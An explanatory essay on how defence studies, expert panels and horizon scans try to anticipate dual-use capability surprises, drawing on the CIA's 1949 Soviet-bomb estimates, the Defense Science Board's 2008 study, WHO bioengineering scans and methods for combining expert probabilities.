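# Forums for anticipating capability surprises in dual-use technologies

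## Capability surprises and why rules come late

A capability surprise is a new ability, or a new use of an old one, that the people responsible are unprepared for, even though somebody may well have foreseen it. For example, the United States had expected a Soviet atomic bomb for three years before the first test on 29 August 1949, but still had the date wrong. Governments, treaty organisations and scientists have since set up many kinds of forum to spot such developments early, including defence studies, expert panels, treaty science boards, one-off conferences and teams that test artificial intelligence. Their warnings have sometimes led to binding rules, though often late.

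*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reviews the estimates that the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates wrote before the first Soviet nuclear test, and finds that three years of analysis made the projections "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated those dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

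The analysts had based their estimate on uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and Britain and the United States were taking control of supplies elsewhere, so the analysts concluded that the Soviet programme had to be short of fuel. Contrary evidence began to arrive in December 1946, when a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was making very pure metallic calcium for shipment east. Calcium of that purity is used to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 the plant was sending 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. In its June 1947 report, the office noted that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but it discounted this evidence because the known ore could not support a project of that size. The ore estimate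 was wrong because Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals.

The White House surprised Moscow in turn when it announced the test on 23 September. According to the History News Network, the Soviets had no idea that the Americans could detect one.

### What counts as a surprise

Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge, tools or materials can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A reactor, for example, can generate electricity or produce plutonium for weapons. Dual use makes surprises harder to spot, because the early signs usually could have an innocent explanation. It also makes rules harder to write, because a ban on the technology would remove its benefits too.

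The broadest review of past surprises is *Capability Surprise* (2009), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. It examined half a century of events that had surprised the United States and found that someone had foreseen nearly every one. It sorted surprises into two kinds.

- "Known" surprises come with clear evidence and potentially catastrophic effects. Preparing for them is difficult, expensive or against the habits of the institution, so nobody prepares enough.
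- "Surprising" surprises lie buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities that look about as plausible, and no country can afford to pursue them all.

The board's example of a "known" surprise is Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt first responded with a $6,000-a-year study. According to the board, two years passed before he started what became the Manhattan Project.

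The Defense Science Board's finding that someone had nearly always predicted the surprise deserves some caution. The board started with events that did surprise the United States and looked backwards for a prediction. Because hundreds of predictions circulate at any time, such a search will rarely fail to find one, but it doesn't count the equally confident warnings that proved wrong, and a decision-maker would need that count. The board comes close to conceding this, because it says the failure lies in choosing which warnings to act on and proposes a five-step process for sifting them.

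Real cases also mix the two kinds. The 1949 test, which is not in the board's table of historical surprises, is an example. The calcium shipments were strong, specific evidence, but the office that received this evidence was focused on Berlin and the Italian elections. By Steury's count, the office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet atomic programme.

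A newer classification by Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) sorts surprises into six forms by the stage of a technology's life at which they occur. It appears in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution.

| Form | What people fail to expect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | That the thing is possible at all | Prions (1982), infectious agents without DNA or RNA, which later forced changes in food and blood safety |
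| Timing | How soon it will arrive | The Soviet bomb of 1949 |
| New application | What people will use it for | Hobby drones that direct artillery and drop grenades in Ukraine |
| Fast diffusion | How quickly and widely it will spread | Smartphones and large language models; electric light took almost 70 years to reach most American homes |
| Delayed effects | What it will do years later, often in another field | Asbestos, a useful industrial material that turned out to cause cancer |
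| Compounding effects | What it will do in combination with other things | The internet, once personal computers and smartphones had brought it to ordinary people |

The Soviet bomb came just under four years before the CIA's most probable date and less than one year before its earliest date, so their figure of at least five years ahead of intelligence estimates is too high.

Langan Riekhof and Lin think that breakthroughs are now a less likely source of surprise because so much research happens in the open, and they worry more about unplanned uses and slow, systemic effects. If they are right, a forum's choice of what to monitor matters a great deal. A panel that reads journals and patents may spot a breakthrough and make a fair guess at its timing. It is much less likely to spot new applications, because a soldier can hang a grenade on a camera drone without publishing or patenting anything.

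A development can also surprise one group but not another. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it shocked policymakers in Washington, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers reacted calmly because they had followed the Chinese publications for years. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a lack of regular contact between the two groups. They add that officials who receive a warning can still be surprised if it comes too early, describes something that seems improbable, or does not suit their agenda.

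### Why rules lag

Rules start at a disadvantage because the benefits and harms of a new technology fall differently. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the usual pattern, in which the benefits arrive early, are concrete and go to identifiable parties, while the harms are diffuse, delayed and shared by everyone. The people who stand to gain therefore have reason to organise long before those who stand to lose.

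The best-known statement of the problem comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a rule would be easy to impose, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify one. By the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge called this later condition "entrenchment", in which firms, habits and other technologies have come to depend on the technology, so changing it means changing them too. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies three assumptions behind the argument, about the order of events, what people can know, and who has the power to intervene. It also points out that Collingridge never made very clear what "early" and "late" mean.

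Collingridge thought societies could escape the dilemma by choosing technologies that stay easy to correct. In practice this meant keeping several options open, preferring small units with low fixed costs to large installations, and watching for error long after the first decision. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. The remedies suit power stations, his favourite subject, better than they suit knowledge, because nobody can withdraw a published method for altering a virus the way an operator can close a reactor that turns out to be a mistake.

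The main objection to the dilemma is that technological risks have proved easier to control than it predicts. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts that industrial democracies have brought many such risks under reasonable control since the 1970s. One reason is that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that regulators already understand and know how to limit. Another reason is that when the danger arises in research itself, control is strong even though very little may be known about the risk. Public funders can attach conditions or halt the work, and the researchers form a small, closely connected group. The article's examples include early gene splicing and experiments to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals.

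This helps only partly with dual-use technology. The same article's list of risks that societies have managed badly includes versatile capabilities whose harm depends on how people use them, and loosely bounded fields such as synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Controls on the technology itself then tend to miss their target, while controls on its use have to reach a great many people. Even the laboratory successes are open to doubt. No catastrophe followed the early gene-splicing work, but according to the article, the scientists may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky. The objection is therefore strongest while a dual-use capability remains in a few laboratories that depend on public money.

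Legal scholars describe a related "pacing problem," in which technology speeds up while the institutions that make law stand still or slow down. Legislatures deadlock and courts take years. Agencies suffer from what lawyers call ossification, which *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) attributes to accumulated procedure. Each new requirement makes it slower and legally riskier to write or revise a rule, until agencies avoid rulemaking and issue informal guidance instead. Some new activities end up under rules written for something else, and others have no rules.

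The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a blog post, treats Collingridge's dilemma as essentially a restatement of the pacing problem, which obscures a useful distinction. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have solved the pacing problem, but it still would not know what to forbid early in a technology's life. Faster lawmaking helps with the late half of Collingridge's dilemma, but the early half requires foresight, which the forums are supposed to supply.

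Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the whole picture of a race. It treats law and technology as two objects whose progress one could measure along the same track, and so it hides what has actually gone wrong. Bennett Moses separates four complaints that usually travel together:

- A new activity may need a special law, whether to ban it, limit it or encourage it.
- Lawyers may not know how an existing rule applies. Early computing raised the question of whether stored data counted as "writing" for the law of wills.
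- An existing rule may cover too much or too little, because its drafters did not have the new practice in mind.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

Only the first is a call for a new kind of rule. A court can often settle the second, and an amendment may deal with the third.

Dickinson takes the objection further and doubts that lateness is usually a fault. Dickinson argues that general law on fraud, injury and contract already applies to new technologies, while hurried special statutes lock in early designs and protect the companies big enough to shape them. This argument is persuasive for many consumer products but much weaker for the worst dual-use risks, because the law of injury mostly works after the event, by making someone pay, and no defendant could pay for a pandemic. Even for these risks, Dickinson is right that legislators who act early have to guess how a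 technology will develop, and that a rule based on a bad guess may be hard to remove.

### Ways of looking ahead

Forums use different methods to anticipate new capabilities. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later, and it usually produces a ranked list. A forecast is narrower and gives a dated probability for a defined event, so that anyone can score it afterwards. The CIA's estimate of mid-1953 as the "most probable date" for the first Soviet atomic bomb did not include a probability. Readers could see in 1949 that the estimate was wrong, but they could not tell how confident its writers had been. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, including dangerous tasks, before or after its release. It gives the firmest evidence of the three methods but comes last, because it requires a system to test.

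Forums also differ in how long they last. A standing body has a mandate to review a field repeatedly, as a treaty's scientific advisory board does. A convening is a meeting, or a short series of meetings, called to settle one question. The Defense Science Board is normally reluctant to recommend new organisations, but it recommended a permanent warning office. Langan Riekhof and Lin likewise want scanning to be continuous, given the pace of innovation. A convening can bring together the right people for its question, but after it ends nobody is responsible for noticing if the answer changes.

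A threshold can make a warning harder to ignore. It is a measurable level, fixed in advance, that triggers a review, a duty or a halt when something crosses it. If the CIA had decided in 1946 that calcium shipments above a few tons a month would require a review of the uranium estimate, the shipments in the Bitterfeld reports would have exceeded that threshold within weeks. The analysts would then have had to explain why they trusted their ore figures over the shipping manifests.

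Warnings can create an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information helps someone do harm. Steury names two Soviet advantages that the American estimates failed to allow for. Soviet scientists could read what the United States had published about its bomb project after the war, and they knew for certain that a bomb could work. Knowing this required no technical detail. A forum that announces a dangerous possibility may give the same kind of help, but if it stays silent, rule-makers remain uninformed.

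### Three dates

Three dates make Collingridge's vague "early" and "late" comparable across technologies. The warning date is when someone first published a credible warning. The capability date is when someone first showed that the thing could be done. The rule date is when a binding rule first applied. The time from warning to capability is how much notice decision-makers had. The time from capability to rule is how long the capability existed without a binding rule, unless the rule came first.

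For the Soviet bomb, the CIA's October 1946 estimate can serve as the warning, although it was an internal document, and the August 1949 test marks when the capability arrived. The US government therefore had 34 months' notice, but for most of that time it believed it had longer.

The dates involve some judgement because experts disagree about which early warnings were credible, and a first demonstration may take place in secret. A rule may also bind only some of the people who could do harm, such as researchers with public grants. An early rule can still be a bad one. A voluntary pause does not count as a binding rule, even if scientists observe it faithfully.

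## The Pentagon's study of capability surprise

The US Defense Department's broadest study of capability surprise was about preparing for new weapons and tactics. It proposed no law or treaty, so it has no rule date. The closest equivalent is the date the Pentagon acted on the study's advice, but it may never have acted on the most important recommendation.

The Defense Science Board finished gathering evidence in August 2008 and published its main volume in September 2009. A February 2009 news report, *New Threats Must Drive Big DoD Changes* (2009), names the study's leaders as Miriam John, a former vice-president of Sandia National Laboratories, and Robert Stein, a former corporate vice-president of the defence contractor Raytheon. Three panels worked separately on new tactics, new technology and rapid fielding (getting a weapon into use faster than an opponent expects). The panels' papers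 appear in a second volume, John and Stein's *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (2010). The panel on tactics thought that armed forces rarely meet a technology they have never heard of, and that more often somebody puts an old technology to a new use or finishes an expected one early.

### Eighteen surprises and their causes

The Defense Science Board started with a list of eighteen events that had surprised the United States, from Pearl Harbor to China's anti-satellite missile launch of 2007. It gave each event a cause and a result. These four turn on technology:

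| Event | Why it surprised the United States | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, the first artificial satellite | Americans thought it was years away and applied the wrong values | The United States created NASA, the military research agency DARPA and a spy-satellite agency |
| Quieter Soviet submarines | The Soviets used foreign technology, and nobody noticed | The United States was ready, because it had expected such a capability in general |
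| The Soviet biological weapons programme | Americans misunderstood Soviet culture and did not foresee the effects of their own actions | Two decades of inattention |
| China's anti-satellite missile | Americans thought China was not up to it, or was years away | A burst of activity and an effort to understand China's motives |

The Soviet submarines are the only entry for which the board credits the Americans with having prepared. The Americans missed how the Soviets were making their submarines quieter but had planned for quieter submarines anyway, so a warning can be useful even when it gets the details wrong.

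Many of the other entries have little to do with technology. China's entry into the Korean War and the seizure of American hostages in Iran were decisions the US government believed nobody would dare to take. The board drew ten recurring reasons for surprise from the whole list. Some are misjudgements of the adversary, such as thinking it incapable or unwilling, and others are choices, such as knowingly accepting a risk. The board said the government chose poorly between warnings partly because it had no mechanism for choosing.

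The board's table fits badly with its finding that someone had foreseen nearly every event. In the table, the board attributes nine of the eighteen surprises to a lack of imagination, in one wording or another, but it writes in the text that this is rarely the reason. The table and the finding can both be right if the person who foresaw the event was far from the people responsible for preparing. However, the table does not show who foresaw each event, when, or how precisely, so a reader cannot tell whether a forecast was a detailed memorandum to the right office or a passing remark.

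The insurgents' roadside bombs in Iraq required no leading-edge science, but the late response to them was expensive. The board lists "too little imagination" among the causes of that surprise. It estimates that the Pentagon spent about $50 billion on rapid-reaction programmes between 2005 and 2009. About 80% of that went to an organisation set up to defeat the bombs and a programme to buy vehicles that could survive them.

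The board also named three dangers it thought the country could already foresee: attacks on computer networks, attacks in space and the use of nuclear weapons. Its members debated adding biological attack. They agreed that it met four of their five tests, since the evidence was clear, the capability was fairly easy to acquire, the damage could be great, and the United States had no sure way to identify or punish an attacker. They were less certain about the fifth test, a lack of preparation, because federal spending on biological defence had grown. They also doubted whether the threat was mainly military, and they left it out. The second reason arose because the Pentagon had commissioned the study, and other defence panels may likewise set aside dual-use dangers that fall mostly on civilians.

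### The five steps

To design a better process, the board looked at organisations that seemed to handle surprise well, including innovative companies, successful hedge fund managers and the British government. It proposed a five-step cycle in which red teams, groups that play the adversary, contribute throughout.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and sift | Scientific and military literature, intelligence, and data on leading researchers and their contacts | Four groups: set aside for now, follow commercial progress, research further, examine in depth |
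| Project the adversary's capability | Developments that need examination in depth, red-team ideas and sudden threats from the field | A worked-out military capability, tested by analysis, simulation, experiment or prototype |
| Net assessment | That capability, American strengths and weaknesses, and possible counter-strategies | Three classes: existing forces can cope, the evidence is too thin so keep watching, or a serious gap exists |
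| Options analysis | The serious gaps | Several possible responses, compared by cost and benefit |
| Decision package | The compared responses | A recommendation to senior leaders, with reasons, alternatives, rough costs and the organisations that should act |

The scan is difficult because there is so much material. The Defense Science Board cites an estimate of more than 600,000 scientific articles in 2003 alone. The board recommended using software to follow innovative people and institutions and the links between them, rather than dividing the literature by subject. The four outcomes of the scan come from a process at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Developments that analysts set aside stay on the list for review in a later cycle.

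Experiments in the second step test whether something can be done at all, while those in the third test whether an adversary could use it in practice and whether that would make a difference. A weapon that works in a laboratory might still fail the third step, for example because it needs more fuel or training than any opponent could supply.

The board wanted a neutral team to compare the responses because, at the Pentagon, the champion of an idea usually also analysed the alternatives. The board said champions "gamed" these comparisons to get the result they wanted.

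### Why one screen is not enough

The later steps are meant to remove false alarms, which can far outnumber real threats even when the screen is good. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that analysts scan 1,000 candidate developments, of which 5 will become real threats. Their screen catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags only 10% of the other 995. Because so many candidates are harmless, that 10% comes to about 100 false alarms, and only about 4% of all the alarms are right.

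If a second and a third examination are each as accurate as the first, the average results look like this:

| Stage | Real threats still in | False alarms still in | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| After one screen | 4 | about 100 | 4% |
| After two | 3.2 | about 10 | 24% |
| After three | 2.6 | about 1 | 72% |

Three stages reduce an unmanageably long list to one short enough for a secretary of defence to read. This depends on the errors at each stage being independent. If the same analysts examine the same documents three times with the same assumptions, they will repeat their first mistakes, and the second and third stages will remove very little. Capability projection helps because it produces new evidence, such as whether a prototype works, that doesn't depend on what the analysts believed beforehand.

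The extra stages also discard real threats. By the end, almost half of the original five are gone, including the one the first screen missed. This is a good reason to repeat the cycle and keep the discarded candidates on file, as the board proposed.

Deciding how to respond to an alarm requires estimates of the harm avoided and the cost of the response, even when the odds are known perfectly. An alarm with a 4% chance of being right justifies a precaution if the harm avoided is more than about 25 times the cost, but not an expensive new weapon to prevent a minor loss. A scan alone provides neither estimate, so the harm has to come from net assessment and the cost from options analysis.

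### The same numbers in hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Suppose a commission later investigates the five real threats in the invented example. It will find that the analysts had flagged four of them, or 80%, and it can truthfully report that someone had foreseen nearly every surprise. But an official who had picked one of the same screen's alarms at random beforehand would have had a 4% chance of picking a real threat.

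The commission's figure also rises as analysts flag more candidates, even though flagging more makes their warnings less useful. It would have reached 100% if the analysts had flagged all 1,000. The Defense Science Board's finding came from the same kind of backward search, so it is no evidence that past forecasters had any skill.

The board's story about flight has the same weakness. On 9 October 1903, the *New York Times* published an article suggesting that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. On the same day, Orville Wright wrote in his diary that assembly had begun. The board concludes that conventional wisdom is often wrong, but sceptics were also right about a great many machines that never flew.

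The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), a naval study that followed the board's, came close to making this criticism. Its summary repeats the board's claim that someone had almost always given a warning, and uses it to argue for a new office. The committee also quotes the writer Nassim Taleb there on "black swans", improbable events of great impact for which people later invent an explanation that makes them look predictable, but it does not connect his point to the board's claim.

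A fair test would collect every warning that officials received in, say, 1995, regardless of outcome, and count how many came true within a fixed period. If the warnings that came true were noticeably more specific or better supported than the rest, the board would be right that a better process could have picked them out. If they looked the same as the rest, more effort at sorting old reports would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on experiments or general resilience.

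Part of the board's case does not depend on hindsight. The board observed that in 2008 nobody below the Secretary of Defense was responsible for the whole path from warning to response, and that some of the steps did not exist anywhere in the department. Those gaps would be worrying even if past surprises had been wholly unpredictable. The board's contrast between foreseeing and choosing is less convincing, because people who cannot tell the 4 real threats from the 100 false alarms have not foreseen much. Helping them choose largely means helping them forecast better.

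### What became of the warning office

The Defense Science Board wanted a Capability Assessment, Warning and Response Office to run the cycle and recommend action directly to the Secretary of Defense. Its director would have two deputies, one from the intelligence agencies and one from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A small permanent staff would work with people on loan from government, industry, laboratories and universities. The office would make enemies by reporting gaps in other people's programmes, even if its reports were accurate. The board expected much of the department to see marginalising the office as a duty, so it also insisted on a protected budget.

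The study's best model for the warning office was a Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in the security of ballistic missile submarines for over 35 years. The programme considers any technically feasible threat, as well as those that intelligence officers have observed, and its budget cannot be diverted to other uses. The board credits it with making the submarine force more resilient. However, the programme has an easier task because it protects only one kind of vessel, whereas the warning office would have had to watch every field of technology.

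The Pentagon does not appear to have created the office. The policy staff replied to the board in a short memorandum in March 2010, *Final Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force 2008 Summer Study* (Hicks, 2010). They welcomed the study and pointed to the new Cyber Command and to efforts to field equipment faster, but did not mention a warning office. That omission is weak evidence that the Pentagon rejected the proposal. The mention of Cyber Command is also weak evidence that the study had influence, because the Secretary of Defense had announced the command in June 2009, three months before the board published its main volume.

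In 2012 the Pentagon set up something similar, the Strategic Capabilities Office, with $60 million to analyse emerging threats, run red teams and demonstrate disruptive technologies. The National Research Council called it a "surprise office" and thought it covered some of the early work of scanning and assessment. However, it reported to the official in charge of buying weapons, whereas the board had wanted an office that reported directly to the Secretary.

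Four years later, the Defense Science Board was still asking for the process. Its *Seven Defense Priorities for the New Administration* (2016) lists the five steps as capabilities that the department needs. The board also complained that commanders stopped exercises when operations began to fail, which prevented the troops from learning how to cope. It had made much the same complaint in 2009, that simulated cyber attacks never went far enough to break anything.

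### Later studies

The National Research Council, then the working arm of the US National Academies, wrote its 2013 study for the head of the Navy. The study's process has six phases. The early ones closely follow the board's cycle, and the later ones cover funding a response, putting it into service and training people to use it. These later phases are a useful correction because the board's cycle ends when a recommendation reaches a senior leader, who can approve a response that no one ever funds.

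A National Research Council committee compared eight ways of assigning the work. It thought that a new office would be unrealistic while money was short, and that just encouraging officers to think about surprise would achieve nothing. The Navy had recently closed an office that lacked the resources, staff and authority to integrate its warfare plans effectively. The committee therefore preferred to enlarge an office that already coordinated budgets across ships, submarines and aircraft. The closure supports the Defense Science Board's fears about budgets and shows that a warning office might not last.

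The naval study's agreement with the Pentagon's should not count as independent confirmation, because Stein and John, who had led the Pentagon's study, were also involved in the naval one. The naval study's interim report, the National Research Council's *Capability Surprise for U.S. Naval Forces* (2013), lists Stein as a member of the committee and John as chair of the Naval Studies Board, which oversaw it.

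Scans of scientific literature tend to miss new uses for old technology, and the naval committee had a better way to find them. The National Research Council describes a 2008 experiment in which Navy advisers gave people from Hollywood access to the web and asked them to find ways of defeating the Marine Corps. It calls the results spectacular, and also reports that students had quickly thought of new surprises that were easy to carry out. Outsiders like these start with what anyone can buy and ask what harm it could do, so they do not need to detect a weak signal in a journal. Their ideas would still need to go through the later steps, since a clever group can produce false alarms just as quickly.

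The committee thought that no amount of surveillance would predict a true black swan, so it also recommended spare power and space on ships, backup radio frequencies, and training in which equipment fails.

The Defense Science Board has kept producing one-off lists. In July 2015 it published a study of strategic surprise that covered eight areas, from missile defence to logistics. The Federation of American Scientists called the study "one-dimensional" in *Defense Science Board on Avoiding Strategic Surprise*, partly because the board never asked whether national policies might make surprise more likely or whether its own proposals could have unintended consequences. Neither question has an obvious place in the five-step cycle, which takes the adversary's plans as given and is meant to produce a counter.

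For its next list, the Defense Science Board (2019) took a "quick look" at what the United States might regret in 2028. It chose ten areas, including biology, which the 2008 study had left out of its three known dangers. The board gave no probabilities and did not define what would count as regret, so nobody will be able to score the list in 2028.

New efforts continue outside the Pentagon. In 2026, the National Academies produced a report for the Army on technology surprise, and Stanford's Tech Futures Lab first met in June. Both are too recent to judge by their results.

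## Horizon scans by expert panels

The Defense Science Board left biological threats off its 2008 list, but they fall within the remit of the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2021 the WHO published *Emerging technologies and dual-use concerns*, a horizon scan of the life sciences. An international panel of experts scored possible concerns anonymously, discussed them, scored them again and settled on 15 priorities.

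According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, the panel drew members from a range of disciplines and looked for scientific and technological developments that could cause concern over the next two decades. Luke Kemp, who had led a scan of bioengineering the year before, prepared the report with three colleagues.

The priorities covered more than laboratory techniques. One was the surge in funding for coronavirus research. Research Professional News' *As concerns grow over bioweapons, there is a need for more scrutiny* quotes the report's warning that within five years this funding could lead to better countermeasures but also to "the discovery of more virulent strains". Science|Business highlights peptide bioregulators, which change how cells work by acting on their receptors and which armies might use for "soldier enhancement". Other priorities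 concerned governance, such as building safety into the design of risky projects and the continued lack of a global framework for dual-use research.

The missing framework made the list even though the panel disagreed sharply about it. Members' scores for the issue appear to have ranged from 1 to 99 on a scale from 1 to 100.

The WHO, which sponsored the panel, was already writing the guidance framework on the responsible use of the life sciences that the panel endorsed. Tucker, in *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025), argues that this is a pattern. After studying how eight WHO foresight documents treat AI, Tucker concluded that the organisation uses such exercises to support its existing positions, because it controls the process and the experts lend it legitimacy. The framework fits that argument, but earlier WHO consultations had also called its absence a critical gap, and the gap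 may have been real. WHO guidance is not binding, so the scan supplies a warning date for its 15 priorities but no rule date.

### From Delphi to IDEA

These scans descend from the Delphi method, which was first used to forecast numbers. Experts answer a question privately. An organiser then shows everyone the anonymous answers, usually with the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. The rounds can continue until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it less embarrassing for a junior member to contradict a famous one, or for anyone to change their mind.

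The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a recent version of Delphi with an open discussion between two rounds of private scoring. WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022) sets out the steps for a companion scan on global health, which had the same organisers and protocol as the dual-use scan but its own experts and list:

1. Investigate. The 29 experts consulted about 270 other people and proposed 68 issues, which the organisers merged into 58. Each expert privately scored every issue from 1 to 100 for impact and plausibility, and noted whether they had heard of it before. The organisers kept the top 27.
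2. Discuss. Each expert researched at least two issues that somebody else had proposed, so at least three people had studied each one. They debated the short list online in February 2021, because the pandemic made a meeting impractical.
3. Estimate. The 16 experts who took part in the discussion scored the short list again, still anonymously.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combined the scores into a new ranking, and the experts agreed to stop at 15.

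The discussion lets experts share evidence and notice when they are using the same word for different things. Unlike members of many committees, they do not have to agree.

Before combining the scores, the organisers adjust them, because some experts mark generously and others harshly. They convert each score to a z-score by subtracting that expert's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the expert's scores are spread. If one expert averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 and gives an issue 80, and another averages 30 with a standard deviation of 20 and gives it 50, both have a z-score of 1 and count as equally keen on the issue. The organisers then average each issue's z-scores across the panel.

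### Two lists for one field

Two scans of bioengineering show how much such a list depends on the people who make it. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues ran the first, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), and Kemp, Adam and colleagues used much the same method for the second, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020). Both teams asked for issues that were plausible, novel, important and moderately broad. "Dual-use research" would have been too broad to help anyone make a decision, and a single symposium on it too narrow.

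| | Bioengineering, 2017 | Bioengineering, 2020 | WHO global health, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who proposed issues | 27, all from the UK and US | 38, from six continents | 29, from all six WHO regions |
| Long list | 70 issues | 83 | 58 |
| Short list | 34 | 41 | 27 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 | 15 |

The 2017 list included human genome editing, illegal drugs made by engineered organisms, and attacks on the computers that run automated laboratories. None of these appeared on the 2020 list, whose new entries included the malicious use of brain chemistry, the influence of philanthropists on research, and "cloud labs" that carry out experiments for remote customers and may not check their purpose. A few topics appeared on both lists in different forms. For example, the 2017 panel considered gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, mainly as a way to control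 disease and invasive species, while the 2020 panel was concerned with their use in farming.

Kemp and colleagues attribute the change to a wider definition of bioengineering, a panel in which half the experts were new, and advances in research. By their count, the wider definition accounts for only two of the 20 issues. One of these was electronic probes that mimic neurons, which they also give as their example of new research because all the underlying work was less than three years old. However, the 2017 panel had voted a closely related issue, brain–machine interfaces, into its top 20 and then removed it as outside the subject, so the wider definition probably mattered more here than the new research.

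The change of experts probably mattered most, because the members of these panels agree so little. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement in their first round with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They got 0.15, which they describe as substantial and highly significant. Chance would almost never produce that figure, but it is still low. The median correlation between two experts' rankings was only 0.11, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A second panel would therefore probably have produced a noticeably different list even if nothing in the field had changed. Running two panels separately in the same month would measure how much the lists differ for this reason.

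The final list can also differ greatly from the first vote. In 2020, 11 of the final 20 issues, including four of the final top five, had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop. Kemp and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion changed people's minds. The workshop had good rules for encouraging this, such as requiring whoever had proposed an issue to stay silent until three others had spoken. But 13 of the 38 experts could not attend, so some of the change in rankings must have come from losing a third of the voters.

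### What the criteria leave out

Because the experts favor novelty, an issue can drop off a list without becoming any less dangerous. Wintle and colleagues report that they dropped some issues, such as the extreme risk from a small, malicious group with growing access to resources, because bioengineers already discussed them widely. Selecting for novelty would also exclude, almost by definition, the Defense Science Board's "known" surprises, which are dangers that everyone can see but nobody prepares for enough. A government that treated the list as its agenda would therefore neglect some of the worst threats.

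They also dropped issues that seemed too improbable or distant, including xenobiology, the engineering of life with a chemistry unlike that of natural organisms. They conceded that being improbable or distant can make an issue a good subject for a horizon scan, and suggested a separate process for such issues.

Kemp and colleagues tried to correct this bias in 2020 by secretly appointing devil's advocates. Two people proposed speculative issues at the start, and two others argued against the prevailing view in the workshop. Four of the nine speculative proposals reached the final list, compared with 20 of the 83 proposals overall. Kemp and colleagues regard the experiment as a success, but nine proposals picked at random would include at least four from the final list about one time in seven. The speculative issues were also not much more novel than the others. On average, 68% of the experts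 had heard of them, compared with 70% for all issues. Still, the method takes almost no extra effort and deserves another trial.

### Combining probabilities

The scores in a horizon scan measure how suitable an issue is for the list, so a decision-maker cannot use them to judge how likely anything is. If panel members give probabilities instead, the organisers have to choose how to combine them, and that choice can easily double the final estimate.

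Suppose four experts put the chance that a dangerous capability will appear within five years at 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. Three common methods give different results:

- For the mean, add the four estimates and divide by four. The answer is 7%.
- For the median, take the middle of the range. With four estimates this is halfway between 2% and 5%, or 3.5%.
- For the geometric mean of odds, first turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). This gives about 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526 and 0.25. Multiply them together and take the fourth root, which is about 0.0406. Then turn the result back into a probability by dividing it by 1.0406. The answer is about 3.9%.

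The methods differ most in how they treat a lone dissenter. The table shows what happens if the most alarmed expert becomes more alarmed, or the least alarmed one decides the event is practically impossible.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 7% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% | 17% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.001%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

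The mean gives the alarmed expert a great deal of influence, since the 20% estimate alone contributes five of the seven percentage points. The median is the same whether that expert says 20% or 60%. The geometric mean of odds gives the alarmed expert some influence, but one person who is almost certain that nothing will happen can cut the panel's estimate by a factor of more than five.

The best method depends on why the expert is alarmed. If that person has seen evidence the others lack, the median hides the panel's most useful information. If the person is alarmed about everything, the mean gives one temperament too much weight. Panelists can try to find out which is true during IDEA's discussion stage, before they give their final estimates. The choice of method can also determine whether a precaution seems worthwhile. One that costs 5% of the harm it would prevent is worth taking if the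 estimated probability is 7%, but not if it is 3.5% or 3.9%. Panels, and surveys that ask when quantum computers will break today's encryption, can avoid some of these problems by publishing the individual estimates beside the summary.

### Have the scans been right?

Few people have checked old lists against what happened. Kemp and colleagues cite one review of a long-running Delphi exercise on health care, which found the predictions accurate for 14 of 18 issues. But a panel can get a good score like this by choosing developments already under way. The review also leaves out any threats the panel missed, and these may be the ones that matter, as with the Pentagon's screening process.

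Supporters of scanning also cite conservation, where annual scans identified microplastics, gene editing against invasive species and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them. However, one recent scan alone listed 15 topics. These three successes were chosen afterwards from a large pool, so they have the same weakness as the Defense Science Board's search for people who had foreseen past surprises.

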